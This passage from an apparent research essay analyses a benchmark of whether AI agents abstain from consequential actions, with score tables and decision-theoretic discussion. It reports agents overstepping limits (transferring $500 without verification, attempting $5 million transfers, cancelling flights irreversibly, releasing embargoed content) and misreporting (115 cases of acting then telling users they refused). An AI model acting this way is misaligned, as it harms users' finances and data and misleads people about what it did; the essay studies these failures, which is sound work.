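| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

Doing well on the tasks did not make a model good at abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, almost exactly what we would expect if success on one half of a pair were independent of success on the other (0.905 × 0.654 = 0.592). GPT-5.5 acts correctly more often than GPT-5 but abstains correctly less often, and the same is true of DeepSeek's newer model compared with its older one. These results cover models available by May 2026, and they are a poor basis for predicting how later models will behave because the trend differs between developers.

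The scores also don't measure harm directly. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for abstaining, the agent didn't take the critical action but also didn't explain or ask anything, which counts as a failure. In 19.7% it went ahead without objecting. In another 2.6%, or 115 cases, it acted and then told the user that it had refused or needed clarification. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight and only afterwards pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

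### Noticing a reason and weighing it

An agent's decision rule considers only the possibilities the agent has represented. If an agent doesn't notice that the registry contradicts the user, its credences about the document stay the same, and it will write the briefing whether it uses Gamma-maximin, maximality or expected utility. Giving the contradiction too little weight is a separate error, which only an agent that has noticed the contradiction can make.

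Liu and colleagues' results contain evidence of both failures but do not measure them separately. On tasks where the problem emerged only while the agent was using its tools, 74% of failures involved an agent that went ahead after the problem had appeared in a tool's output. In those cases the agent had the information but may not have recognised that it mattered.

A few transcripts are clearer. GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying a payment was missing and transferred $500 anyway. Because these agents had identified the problem, a rule that weighed the possible loss against the benefit of going ahead might have stopped them.

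Some evidence also suggests that the models ignored the stakes. When a task called for abstaining, their final messages amounted to a refusal 63.0% of the time if the task would change something and 62.0% if it only asked for information. An agent that weighed consequences would presumably refuse more often in the first case. In the category where the user asks for an unusually consequential action, no model got more than 53.3% of pairs right, even though the request contains the reason to pause. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

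The cancelled flight is harder to classify. Suppose its payoffs match the migration's, with +10 for a successful rebooking, −40 for losing the old seat without finding a new one, and 0 for keeping the old flight. Checking the new booking first is then like the engineer's review. With a probability of success between 0.7 and 0.9, every rule selects checking if it lowers the payoff by less than 2, so disagreement between the rules can't explain why seven models cancelled first. They either overlooked the possibility that rebooking would fail or didn't consider checking before the irreversible cancellation.

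Credal sets might also help an agent notice that something is wrong. In the CoQA test, the adapters were given no indication that the passage was wrong, yet they disagreed enough for commitment to fall from 40% to 4% with Llama. But Manchingal and colleagues tested short answers, and a wrong passage is a much cruder problem than a missing verification tool in a long series of actions.

Other benchmarks that Liu and colleagues describe test parts of the same ability. ToolBeHonest tests whether models recognise that a task is unsolvable with the tools they have, and leading models scored only 37–45%. FixedBench tests whether coding agents leave a bug alone when someone has already fixed it. Luo, Wen and Wang adapted existing web and terminal tasks so that some became impossible, and measured how quickly agents stopped. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a checkpoint before each tool call,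 which blocks the call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. This checkpoint would block the $500 transfers, where verification was plainly missing, but it can't block a call over a contradiction it doesn't detect.
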